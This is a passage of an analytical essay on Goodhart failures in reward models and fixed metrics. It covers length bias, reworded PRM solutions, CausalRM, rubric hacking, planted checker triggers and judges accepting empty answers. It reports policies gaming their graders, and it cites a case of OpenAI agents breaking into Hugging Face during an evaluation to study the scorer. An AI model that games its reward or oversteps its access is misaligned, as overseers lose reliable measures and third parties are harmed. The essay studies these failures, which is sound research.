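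The fact that a grader is learned is only weak evidence that it has exploitable errors, and a developer who has measured the errors directly should rely on those measurements instead. However, the measurements cover only the outputs that the policy has produced so far. A developer can predict how a program will grade new outputs by reading its rules, but can't do the same for a network by reading its weights.

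## Features that go with quality but do not produce it: causal Goodhart

A reward model can predict many human preferences from features that merely accompany good answers. Length is the usual example. If well-informed writers have more to say, the longer answers in the training data will tend to be better, and a reward model that favours length will fit the comparisons better than one that ignores it. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. This looks like causal Goodhart, as when the coach gave his players high-heeled shoes. Researchers disagree about whether it is a separate danger for learned graders or just regressional error.

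### How length comes to earn reward

The training loss for a reward model falls whenever the scores predict people's choices better, whether the scores rely on features that improve a reply or features that only go with better replies. Bullet points can earn reward in the same way as length, if the writers who use them also check their facts. Agreement with the user can also earn reward, because users who state an opinion are often right, so replies that agree with them are often correct. But a policy that agrees with everyone will be wrong whenever the user is.

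A small model shows why accurate data does not prevent this. Suppose that the quality of answers, Q, is normally distributed with variance 1, and that the reward model has two clues to it. One is an imperfect impression of the content, C, which equals Q plus noise. The other is length, L, which on a suitable scale also equals Q plus noise. If both noises are normal and independent with variance 1, the best possible estimate of quality is

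score = (C + L) / 3

Length therefore gets as much weight as content, and more comparisons of the same kind would only confirm this. A reward model that measured content more precisely would give length less weight. For example, if the noise in C had a variance of 0.1, the weight on L would fall from 1/3 to 1/12.

A fixed metric can have the same fault if its author writes it in. Lv and colleagues did this deliberately in their program, which rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" that often appear in good reasoning but don't make it good. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) compares hand-written rules with two kinds of reward model and rates the rules as the most prone to exploitation if specified wrongly, but also the most transparent.

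### A separate mechanism or a kind of noise

Garrabrant had found no good AI example of causal Goodhart, but his co-author Manheim took the mechanism more seriously. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim (2018) argued that causal Goodhart requires an action that changes the causal structure, not just a misunderstanding of the causes at work. An example is killing the birds that eat a crop when those birds also eat other pests. Manheim expected such failures to appear after deployment, because test designers usually limit an AI system to actions whose effects they understand.

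Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional error because they see it as a more general form of the same problem. Noise correlates with the proxy score because it is part of that score, but increasing the noise does nothing for the goal. The same is true of padding. Their expectation is plausible because if a policy gets half of its extra score from better content and half from padding, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy score, as it would with a noisy proxy.

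Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. In that version, longer answers really are better throughout the training data but stop being better somewhere beyond it. Both accounts predict a long-winded policy, which Gao and colleagues say they have seen in other experiments. A curve of gold scores can't show which account is right.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues the opposite, that reward hacking is a causal failure. In his account, training changes surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, which raises the reward model's estimate but leaves the true preference unchanged. He does not test this experimentally, and the details of his argument are weak. His causal diagram has no path from the response to the true preference, which would mean that no response is better than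 any other.

As a remedy, Fokoué proposes assigning response templates at random, so that the format doesn't depend on the content. He would use the templates as an instrument, a variable that affects preference only through the quality of the response. But a template that changes only the format doesn't fit this definition, because it can affect preference only through the format. Random formatting would still help, because it breaks the correlation between format and quality in the comparisons. In the small model above, if L were no longer correlated with Q, its weight in the best estimate would be zero.

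Collecting more comparisons reduces the errors that come from having too few, but it does not reduce the weight on length unless length varies independently of quality in the new comparisons. This seems to be the best reason for keeping the two mechanisms apart.

### The same text has the same quality

Calling any of this causal raises a difficulty. A player in high-heeled shoes can measure the same as a naturally tall player and differ in ability. But if the true reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, identical answers to the same prompt have the same true reward, whether the policy wrote them by chance or because training taught it to pad. The reward model's score depends on the same text, so choosing the text fixes both the score and the true reward, and the error on a single answer is just a wrong score.

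The causal label is useful only when we consider the policy as a whole. In the training data, length went with quality because of something unobserved, such as how much the writer knew. Reinforcement learning changes the process that produces the answers and can make them longer without adding knowledge. The correlation between length and quality then weakens, even though each possible answer has the same true reward as before. This also fits Manheim's narrow definition, because the training itself broke the link.

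This difficulty doesn't arise in some tasks, because the grader doesn't observe everything the goal depends on. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A real grasp normally causes the appearance of one, but the hand produced the appearance directly. In such tasks, two outputs can look identical to the grader but differ in true reward, so the causal description applies even to a single output.

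Garrabrant's criterion suggests a way to test whether an error in scoring text is causal. A causal error should shrink under best-of-n, which only selects among answers, and appear under reinforcement learning. In the small model, the score is a Bayes estimate, so answers from the original policy that score 2 have an average quality of 2, however strict the selection. But padding that adds 3 to L adds 1 to the score and nothing to quality. At the same proxy score, a policy trained by reinforcement learning should have a lower true reward than best-of-n, and features such as length should account for the gap. This prediction is inferred from the definitions and is not an established result.

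The prediction holds only if the hidden cause still varies among the n draws. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a metric and a goal with a shared cause are uncorrelated once that cause is fixed. Suppose the reward model learned from comparisons between a knowledgeable model that wrote long answers and an ignorant one that wrote short ones. If all n draws come from one model with the same knowledge, selecting the longest may not improve quality. A gap could also come from extremal Goodhart, because reinforcement learning produces texts that the original policy would almost never write, and the reward model may score those inaccurately.

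Gao's experiments come close to the right conditions, because one policy generated both the training pairs and the candidates. Reinforcement learning showed a larger initial gap between proxy and gold scores, which fits the causal account, but it also reached a higher peak gold score, which does not. Without a breakdown by feature, these results don't settle the question.

### What rephrasing removed

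A more direct method is to alter the suspected feature, keep the content, and see whether the score changes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this with a process reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on 2024 AIME problems. The only reward came from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates at each step how likely a solution is to succeed. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent.

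Tiwari and colleagues then took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and reworded them without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 43 per cent of this gain (0.169). The remaining 57 per cent does not measure better reasoning. The policy solved almost none of its own training problems, so there was little improvement in reasoning to reward, and rewording leaves other misleading features in place, such as elaborate but flawed arguments.

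The experiment did not reword the untrained policy's solutions as a control. If rewording lowers the score of any text, part of the 0.169 has nothing to do with training. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording ordinary solutions changed scores by only −0.02 on average, but they ran that test on the 7-billion-parameter version of the grader, and the policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter one. If the smaller grader is equally stable on ordinary solutions, the result is more worrying, because a developer who tested it on such solutions before training would have found almost no sensitivity to wording.

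The results of such checks also depend on which feature the developer changes. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five graders on 4,687 solutions, changing the solutions but preserving their final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was the most affected by step inflation, with an inflation rate of 47.6 per cent. Yet when Tiwari and colleagues made solutions wordier, the 7-billion-parameter version's scores fell by only 0.01 on average. A grader's scores may therefore barely change when a solution has extra words but still rise when it has extra steps. Some of the score changes may also be justified, because two solutions with the same final answer can differ in the quality of their reasoning.

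Rewording shows that the wording affected the score, but not that it had accompanied good solutions in the grader's training data, as the causal account requires. To help test this, researchers could use best-of-n to select solutions from the untrained policy with the same average reward of 0.641, then reword them. If the trained policy had learned to change its wording independently of its mathematics, the selected solutions should lose less than 0.169.

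### A reward model that separates the features

If misleading features are a main cause of reward hacking, a reward model that ignores them should train better policies. Developers can already correct for a feature they have identified, for example by giving length its own component of the score and discarding that component. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, wanted a method that doesn't require anyone to name the features in advance.

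A standard reward model converts a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from it. Yang's model, CausalRM, converts the embedding into two parts. The score depends only on the first part, which should contain whatever people's preferences depend on. The second part is for everything else, such as length. Three additions to the training loss support this division:

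- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding from the two parts together, which discourages the model from throwing information away.
- A second predictor learns to predict preferences from the second part, while the rest of the model learns to make that predictor fail.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier alternatives, GoalRM and InfoRM. GoalRM adds a loss that trains the model to separate preferred from rejected replies in its embeddings. InfoRM limits the information in the embedding but doesn't divide the embedding. All four used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The table gives results on test questions from the same sources as the training data. The policy started at 66.9 per cent accuracy on the mathematics questions.

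| Reward model | Mathematics pairs ranked correctly (%) | Policy accuracy in mathematics after training (%) | Ranking accuracy lost to a planted phrase in dialogue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 67.8 | 11.4 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 | 8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 | 1.7 |

CausalRM also gave nearly the same average score to mathematics answers of every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between length groups. The other models' scores varied much more and tended to be lower for longer answers, so length bias can favor short answers as well as long ones.

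The last column comes from a test of what Yang and colleagues call sycophantic bias. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 per cent of the preferred replies in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, then tested the reward models on pairs in which preferred and rejected replies were equally likely to have it. The phrase has little to do with agreeing with a user's opinions, so this is weak evidence about sycophancy. It is better evidence about misleading features in general, because the phrase was more common in preferred replies but did not improve them.

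The results suggest that CausalRM is more robust than the alternatives, but its design does not explain why. Nothing in the training loss identifies a feature as misleading. The first part has to predict preferences, and the second predictor removes anything that predicts preferences from the second part. A misleading feature that predicts preferences therefore belongs in the first part, where it affects the score. When only one reply in a training pair had the planted phrase, that reply was preferred about 94 per cent of the time (0.64/0.68). The limit on information should not exclude such a useful clue, since recording it takes only a single yes or no. Fokoué makes the general point that data on which features accompany an outcome cannot show which features produce it unless we add causal assumptions or intervene.

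The table also gives some reason to doubt that misleading features explain most of the reward hacking in these runs. InfoRM was the second most robust to the planted phrase, but its policy ended 18.9 points below where it started. GoalRM lost 8.9 points to the phrase, but its policy finished only 1.5 points behind CausalRM's. The comparison is rough because the phrase test used dialogue and the policies trained on mathematics.

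### Formats that satisfy a rule

Fixed metrics provide clearer cases of a policy raising the score through something other than the goal. The policy that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected English answers raised its score without changing its mathematics, as did the policy that learned to put its answers in a box. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the format was an additional cause of the metric, and both policies changed the format directly.

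These changes did little harm because of how format enters the score. If we count a correct answer and an acceptable format as 1 each, and their absence as 0, an answer-matching program computes

score = correctness × format

An acceptable format earns nothing without a correct answer. Once every answer has an acceptable format, the score equals correctness, so the policy has made the proxy more accurate by adapting to it. The toy reward model instead adds length and content together, so padding raises a bad answer's score as much as a good one's.

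The author of a fixed metric can also add features together, as DeepSeek-AI did with its accuracy and format rewards. A wrong answer with the right tags therefore scored higher than a wrong answer without them. But the format reward had a maximum. When every answer in a group has the tags, GRPO subtracts the same amount from each, so the tags no longer affect training. A reward that keeps rising with length has no such limit.

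Fixed metrics do more damage when they check a consequence of the goal that the policy can produce without achieving the goal. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of logic problems in which a model must find a general rule that explains labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the model's output gave the right labels. A correct rule produces the right labels, but so does a list of them, and trained policies learned to write the list. One model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard problems. In one training run, the proxy score and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, and a redesigned checker kept the gap between them near zero. The original checker's author could have found this fault by reading the program, whereas a developer has to test a reward model for each feature that might distort its scores.

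## Error outside the range where the grader was built: extremal Goodhart

People who think learned graders fail in additional ways rely heavily on extremal Goodhart, since a reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike its training data. An answer-matching program has no training data, but it may also fail in unfamiliar cases. Its developer chose it because its scores tracked the goal in familiar cases, and they may not do so elsewhere. Wang and colleagues therefore treat this breakdown as a risk for every proxy, whether developers build it from human annotations, AI labels or programs.

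A fixed metric usually fails in unfamiliar conditions either because its author left out part of the goal or because the relationship between score and goal changes when the policy behaves differently.

### Leaving out part of the goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied metrics that leave out some of what matters. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person is better off with more of any of them. Resources are scarce, so past some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The person gives an optimiser a score that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

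Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that nothing can fall below zero. If the optimiser treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these points:

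| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade is worthwhile at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the other two are plentiful. But the optimiser keeps making the same trade after it stops being worthwhile.

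Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles anywhere, every attribute the score ignores ends at its lowest possible value, because if it were any higher, lowering it would allow a slightly higher score. They also prove that under any incomplete score and with any optimiser, utility eventually becomes arbitrarily low if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

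The second condition explains why answer-matching programs avoid this problem when the goal is only a correct final answer: they check everything that matters. When the goal is a good explanation, they don't check clarity or rigour, and both can get much worse.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty hand-written proxies in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size.

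In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which gave a higher average speed. Suppose one car in 20 stops, which lowers the average speed by 5 per cent. If the other 19 then drive 10 per cent faster, the average still rises by 4.5 per cent overall. But the stopped car never arrives, so the average commute keeps getting longer.

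A higher average speed generally means a shorter commute as long as every car keeps moving. Once the agent learns to stop a car, the relationship reverses. This is a change of regime in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and it occurred with a proxy that nobody had fitted to data.

The pandemic task shows the other route to failure, because its proxy counted health and economic harm but ignored political harm. The larger agent imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but might have caused unrest in a real country.

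In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a developer could not have ruled out these failures by checking that the two were correlated. Besides network size, longer training could trigger a failure. In the Atari game, it raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one.

These results fit Demski and Garrabrant's worry that extremal failures arrive with little warning. They also count against the idea that only learned graders fail abruptly, since average gold scores over many prompts fell smoothly in Gao and colleagues' experiments with learned graders. But Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be faulty, and four of the nine did no harm, so the experiment does not show how often carefully written metrics fail this way.

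### How a fixed reward turns against the goal

Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, often found the same rise and fall under fixed proxies in a wide range of Markov decision processes. In these environments, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. Karwowski explains the fall geometrically.

In such an environment, we can calculate a policy's average reward by multiplying the share of time it spends in each state by the reward there, then adding up the results. The agent can divide its time only in certain ways. Suppose a robot can tidy, wash dishes or stand idle. The goal gives 2 points for a full day of tidying and 1 for a full day of washing, while the proxy gives 1 for tidying and 2 for washing. The robot starts idle, and training moves it in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, so its washing time grows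 twice as fast as its tidying time.

Both rewards rise while the robot still has idle time. The idle time runs out when the robot spends a third of the day tidying and two thirds washing, which gives a true reward of 1.33. After that, the robot can raise the proxy reward only by replacing tidying with washing. It ends up washing all day, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1.

The proxy had the same fault throughout, and the robot never entered an unfamiliar state. The true reward started to fall because the robot reached the limit of what was possible, as in Garrabrant's disc.

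Karwowski derives a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. The geometry suggests how such a rule can work. The proxy, the goal and a change in the policy can be drawn as arrows. If the change makes an angle α with the proxy, and the proxy makes an angle of at most θ with the goal, the change is certain to help whenever α + θ is less than 90 degrees. In the robot's case, θ is 37 degrees. At first the change points straight along the proxy, so α is zero. When the idle time runs out, α jumps to 72 degrees, the sum exceeds 90 degrees, and training should stop. However, a developer who cannot measure the goal may not know θ.

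A proxy can also fail badly because of what looks like a small error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent with a terminal goal, which is valuable in itself, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching it. The terminal goal has a reward of M, but after each visit the agent must wait a very long time in a state with no reward. The instrumental goal has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of M/20. If M is 1,000 and the agent can reach the terminal goal once every 10,000 steps, pursuing it earns an average of 0.1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 50 per step on the proxy, so the agent stays there indefinitely and receives a true reward of −1 per step.

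### What fitting adds

In all these examples, the grader computed exactly what its author had written. A learned grader can fail in the same ways if its labellers overlook part of the goal. It can also be wrong about things its labellers judged correctly, because many scoring functions that agree on the training data differ outside it. This second kind of error is model insufficiency, and the policy's movement during training exposes it.

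Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 graders for robots. They say that hand-written criteria give strong guarantees only where the criteria and their physical assumptions represent the task, while the credibility of learned graders depends on how well they generalise beyond their data. Both kinds of grader therefore work only within some range, but the limits of that range have different causes.

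If model insufficiency matters in practice, a learned grader should become less accurate as the policy changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for a related effect in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 language models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which the judges detected. Stronger models tended to reason consistently from an early mistake, so their wrong solutions read like good ones.

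Even if the judge had accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its J (the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts) would have been only 0.17. A better judge might not have helped much, because GPT-4o's advantage over a judge with 7 billion parameters was smaller when the solutions came from strong models.

However, none of the models in this comparison had trained against the judge. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes for a judge to miss. Suppose a weak model is wrong 60 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 32 per cent of its wrong answers. Then 19 per cent of all the model's answers are false positives. If a strong model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 83 per cent of its wrong answers, only 8 per cent of its answers are false positives. So a judge can miss a much larger share of a stronger model's errors and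 still reward fewer wrong answers overall.

Gupta and Joshi treat drift of this kind as only a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer. (Answer-matching programs also get less accurate on stronger models' answers, but mainly by rejecting correct ones.) They report a clearer case from a training run in which the policy's most common answer served as the answer key. Over roughly the first 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 per cent to 48 per cent while the proxy score kept rising. But the answer key changed along with the policy, so the result is weak evidence about a fixed reward model.

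### Training against a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured drift during training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three members of a panel of stronger models rejected it. They also had models that couldn't see the rubric compare the trained policy's answers with the original policy's on a seven-point scale.

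| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Fall in overall quality, medicine (points) | 2.26 | 0.95 |
| Fall in overall quality, science (points) | 1.65 | 0.31 |

The rise under the weak judge does not by itself show that the judge became less accurate. If real progress slows, wrong credits make up a larger share of new credits even when their number stays the same. For example, with 39 wrong credits and 61 valid ones, the wrong share is 39 per cent, but if valid credits drop to 21, it rises to 65 per cent. Slower progress is probably not the whole explanation, because Mahmoud and colleagues report that training also produced more wrong credits.

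The policy also had probably not moved outside the range where the judge was built. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion in 36 per cent of cases, credited something the answer had not said in 35 per cent, and matched the topic or concept too loosely in 29 per cent. These proportions barely changed during training. An extremal failure should bring new kinds of error as the policy leaves the familiar range, but here the judge seems to have made more of the errors it was already making.

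The strong judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often, and the wrong share did not grow. So a learned grader doesn't always drift, at least over the distance this policy travelled. The evidence for both judges is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main setting only once, but they found the same pattern under the weak medical judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

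### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

The policy's answers got worse despite the strong judge. In the medical run, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4 per cent when it judged without one. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on the seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

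The rubrics help explain this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that check whether claims are true or that something undesirable is absent. Listing what a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria about content, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

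This closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with completeness as an attribute in the score and conciseness as one it largely ignores. A language model applied the rubric, but the rubric was a fixed list, so applying it more accurately could not add the missing criteria. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with different weights. The models that judged without a rubric may also value brevity more than a patient or doctor would.

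The same problem affects benchmarks. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. But 76.1 per cent of the weight in those rubrics also goes to criteria that reward content, so a higher HealthBench score does not show that the answers were better overall.

### Retraining on fresh outputs

If a reward model fails because its data doesn't cover the policy's current outputs, developers can collect comparisons of those outputs and train it again. Gao and colleagues worked out how much this should help. Their formula for reinforcement learning gives a gain in gold score of d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that developers divide the same distance into k rounds of length d/k and retrain the reward model for each round. The total gain is then

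k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b d log k

so retraining adds b d log k. With the earlier values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round reaches its peak gain of 1.79 when d is about 4.5. Four rounds over the same distance would gain 4.28. The extra term depends on b but not on a, so if Gao and colleagues are right about what the constants represent, retraining reduces extremal error and leaves regressional error as it was.

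The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, but a policy that has already improved may have less left to gain. It also assumes that the distances from each round add up, which may not hold if the policy changes direction between rounds, just as walking north and then east leaves you closer to home than walking the same distance in a straight line.

The formula also can't hold for a large number of short rounds. Because the original curve has infinite slope at d = 0, the formula implies that developers could achieve a gain of any size over a fixed total distance by retraining often enough. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance per round, but they don't know what that distance is.

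In the later experiment by Wolf and colleagues, retraining reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, which supports the general idea. Testing the log k term itself would require comparing runs that cover the same total distance in different numbers of rounds.

People can also revise a fixed metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the person always scores the attributes that currently offer the most utility per unit of resources. The guarantee also requires that the optimiser waste no resources and change the world slowly enough for the person to respond. In the recommendation example, the person would begin by scoring revenue and engagement, then stop the optimiser when all four attributes reached 5, where utility is highest.

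The advantage of a learned grader is that nobody has to work out what is missing from it. If the policy's answers have become too long, labellers only have to prefer the shorter ones, and retraining adjusts the scores. But labellers can correct only the faults they notice. If they miss a strong model's well-disguised mistakes, as the judges in Zhou's experiment did, retraining will not teach the grader to penalise them.

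One test of whether an extremal failure comes from learning is whether unlimited correct labels and a large enough network would remove it. They would remove the errors of Gao's proxies, but they would not make average speed a good measure of commuting time or add conciseness to a rubric that leaves it out. We can use Mahmoud's runs to estimate roughly how much each kind of failure contributed. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed 58 per cent of the loss in overall quality in medicine and 81 per cent in science. These figures probably overstate the extremal error that learning added, because the weak judge made many of the same mistakes before the policy had changed. The remaining loss is only a rough upper limit on the harm done by the rubrics, because the strong judge made mistakes too.

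## Inputs the policy discovers: adversarial Goodhart

More and better labels make a learned grader wrong less often, but a policy in training may still find the inputs that the grader misjudges. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers have got language-model judges to approve a response containing only a colon. People who think learned graders fail in ways that fixed metrics don't regard such inputs as the clearest example, because nobody chose to reward them. Defenders of fixed metrics reply that a program checking an exact condition has no such inputs. Both sides call the policy's behaviour adversarial, though it isn't obvious that a policy in training is an adversary.

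### Whether a policy in training is an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversary has a goal of its own, but a policy may not have one at the start of reinforcement learning. In that respect, the policy is more like the cobra breeders, who had no use for dead snakes before the bounty. Unlike the breeders, who knew about the bounty, a policy can change in response to a grader without representing it.

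Gao and colleagues used a different criterion, under which adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". They thought their own models were too weak to do this. But their reward models were frozen and received only text, so a policy could manipulate them only by writing text that they overrated, and their policies did write such text. Their criterion therefore depends entirely on the word "actively" to separate adversarial Goodhart from the other kinds.

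One objection to the four-way division is that the adversarial category is far broader than the others and concerns agents, while the others concern statistics. Manheim has accepted that this category is the least clear of the four and needs more work. The objection seems right for trained policies, because the category covers two processes that call for different precautions.

A policy can discover these inputs through blind reinforcement. It happens to write something that the grader wrongly accepts, and the update makes that output more likely. The policy doesn't need to understand the grader. It can also discover them by reasoning about the grader, working out from what it can read or infer how its work will be scored, and then writing an output designed to score well. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a non-profit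 that evaluates AI models, found that when OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Blind reinforcement can only strengthen an output that the policy already writes occasionally, so a developer can estimate the danger by sampling from the policy. Whether a training run finds such an output should also depend on luck. A policy that reasons about its grader, however, could exploit an error on its first attempt, and giving it longer to think should make this more likely.

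Wang and colleagues describe exploitation of the evaluator as a "phase transition", in which the policy stops treating the grader as a fixed constraint and begins to model it as something to manipulate. This description fits the second process, but experiments with planted errors show that a policy can learn to exploit its judge without going through such a transition.

### When a planted error takes over

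In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract strings of decimals. They took an accurate answer checker and introduced one deliberate fault at a time. One version accepted any output containing the word "python", whatever the answer, and another did the same for "Certainly". The table gives the share of new questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly on a single attempt after training.

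| Fault in the checker | Correct answers after training (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 |

Before training, the model answered 20.6 per cent of problems correctly, so a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little harm. But a checker that initially accepted very few wrong answers destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic.

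The two words did different amounts of damage because the policies wrote different text with each. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program, followed by an invented output, so reinforcing the word also reinforced the invented output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They use the true reward to compute the advantage of each output that contains the trigger, then average the results. Suppose 20 per cent of all answers are correct, so the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.4. A correct answer then has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If 30 per cent of the outputs containing the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.25. If only 10 per cent are correct, it is −0.25.

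They then planted dozens of three-word phrases, one per training run, in the checker for a 7-billion-parameter model. They reported four in detail. The table adds the product of the two measurements made before training.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs before training (%) | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
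| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1 | 0.033 | 0.68 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the experiment with the rule that the fall in accuracy follows a trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The rule accounts for why the more common of the first two phrases caused a collapse while the rarer one died out, even though both accompanied worse answers. As the policy learned to answer correctly, "let me verify" disappeared before it could spread, because outputs containing it were usually wrong.

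But the rule fails if taken literally. As the product rises from −0.017 to 0.033, the final reward rises from 0.02 to 0.89 and then falls to 0.68. Egashira and colleagues name two factors but don't multiply them. A phrase associated with good answers spreads even if it starts out rare. Training then stalls, because every output containing the phrase earns full reward whether or not the sum is right. Only a phrase that is both common and associated with bad answers produces a collapse.

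The rule also doesn't explain what happened when Gupta and Joshi made the "python" fault fire only some of the time. When it fired 80 per cent of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, the policies didn't exploit the fault. Gupta and Joshi say the conditional advantage was too low at 50 per cent, but it is computed from the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the fault fires.

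Comparing rewards explains the pattern better. A policy that always uses the trigger is nearly always wrong, and its average reward is about equal to the fraction of the time the fault fires. A policy that does the arithmetic earns an average reward equal to its accuracy, which reached about 0.9 with a correct checker. If the fault always fires, doing the arithmetic can never earn more than using the trigger. If the fault fires 80 per cent of the time, doing the arithmetic eventually earns more, and at 50 per cent this happens much sooner.

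All of this is consistent with blind reinforcement. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word "python" during training learned as if the fault did not exist. A policy that could read the checker's code would not need to produce the word by chance first.

### Stock phrases and empty answers

Policies have found errors that nobody planted in language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and colleagues, who tested judges on responses with no content, such as single symbols and generic phrases that models use to begin reasoning. The average false positive rate was 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.0 per cent for GPT-o1. When a policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94.26 per cent of its outputs came to consist of one stock opening and nothing else.

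Li and colleagues, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, trained policies on mathematics against a judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and the policies had converged on this behaviour within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88 per cent of the false positives.

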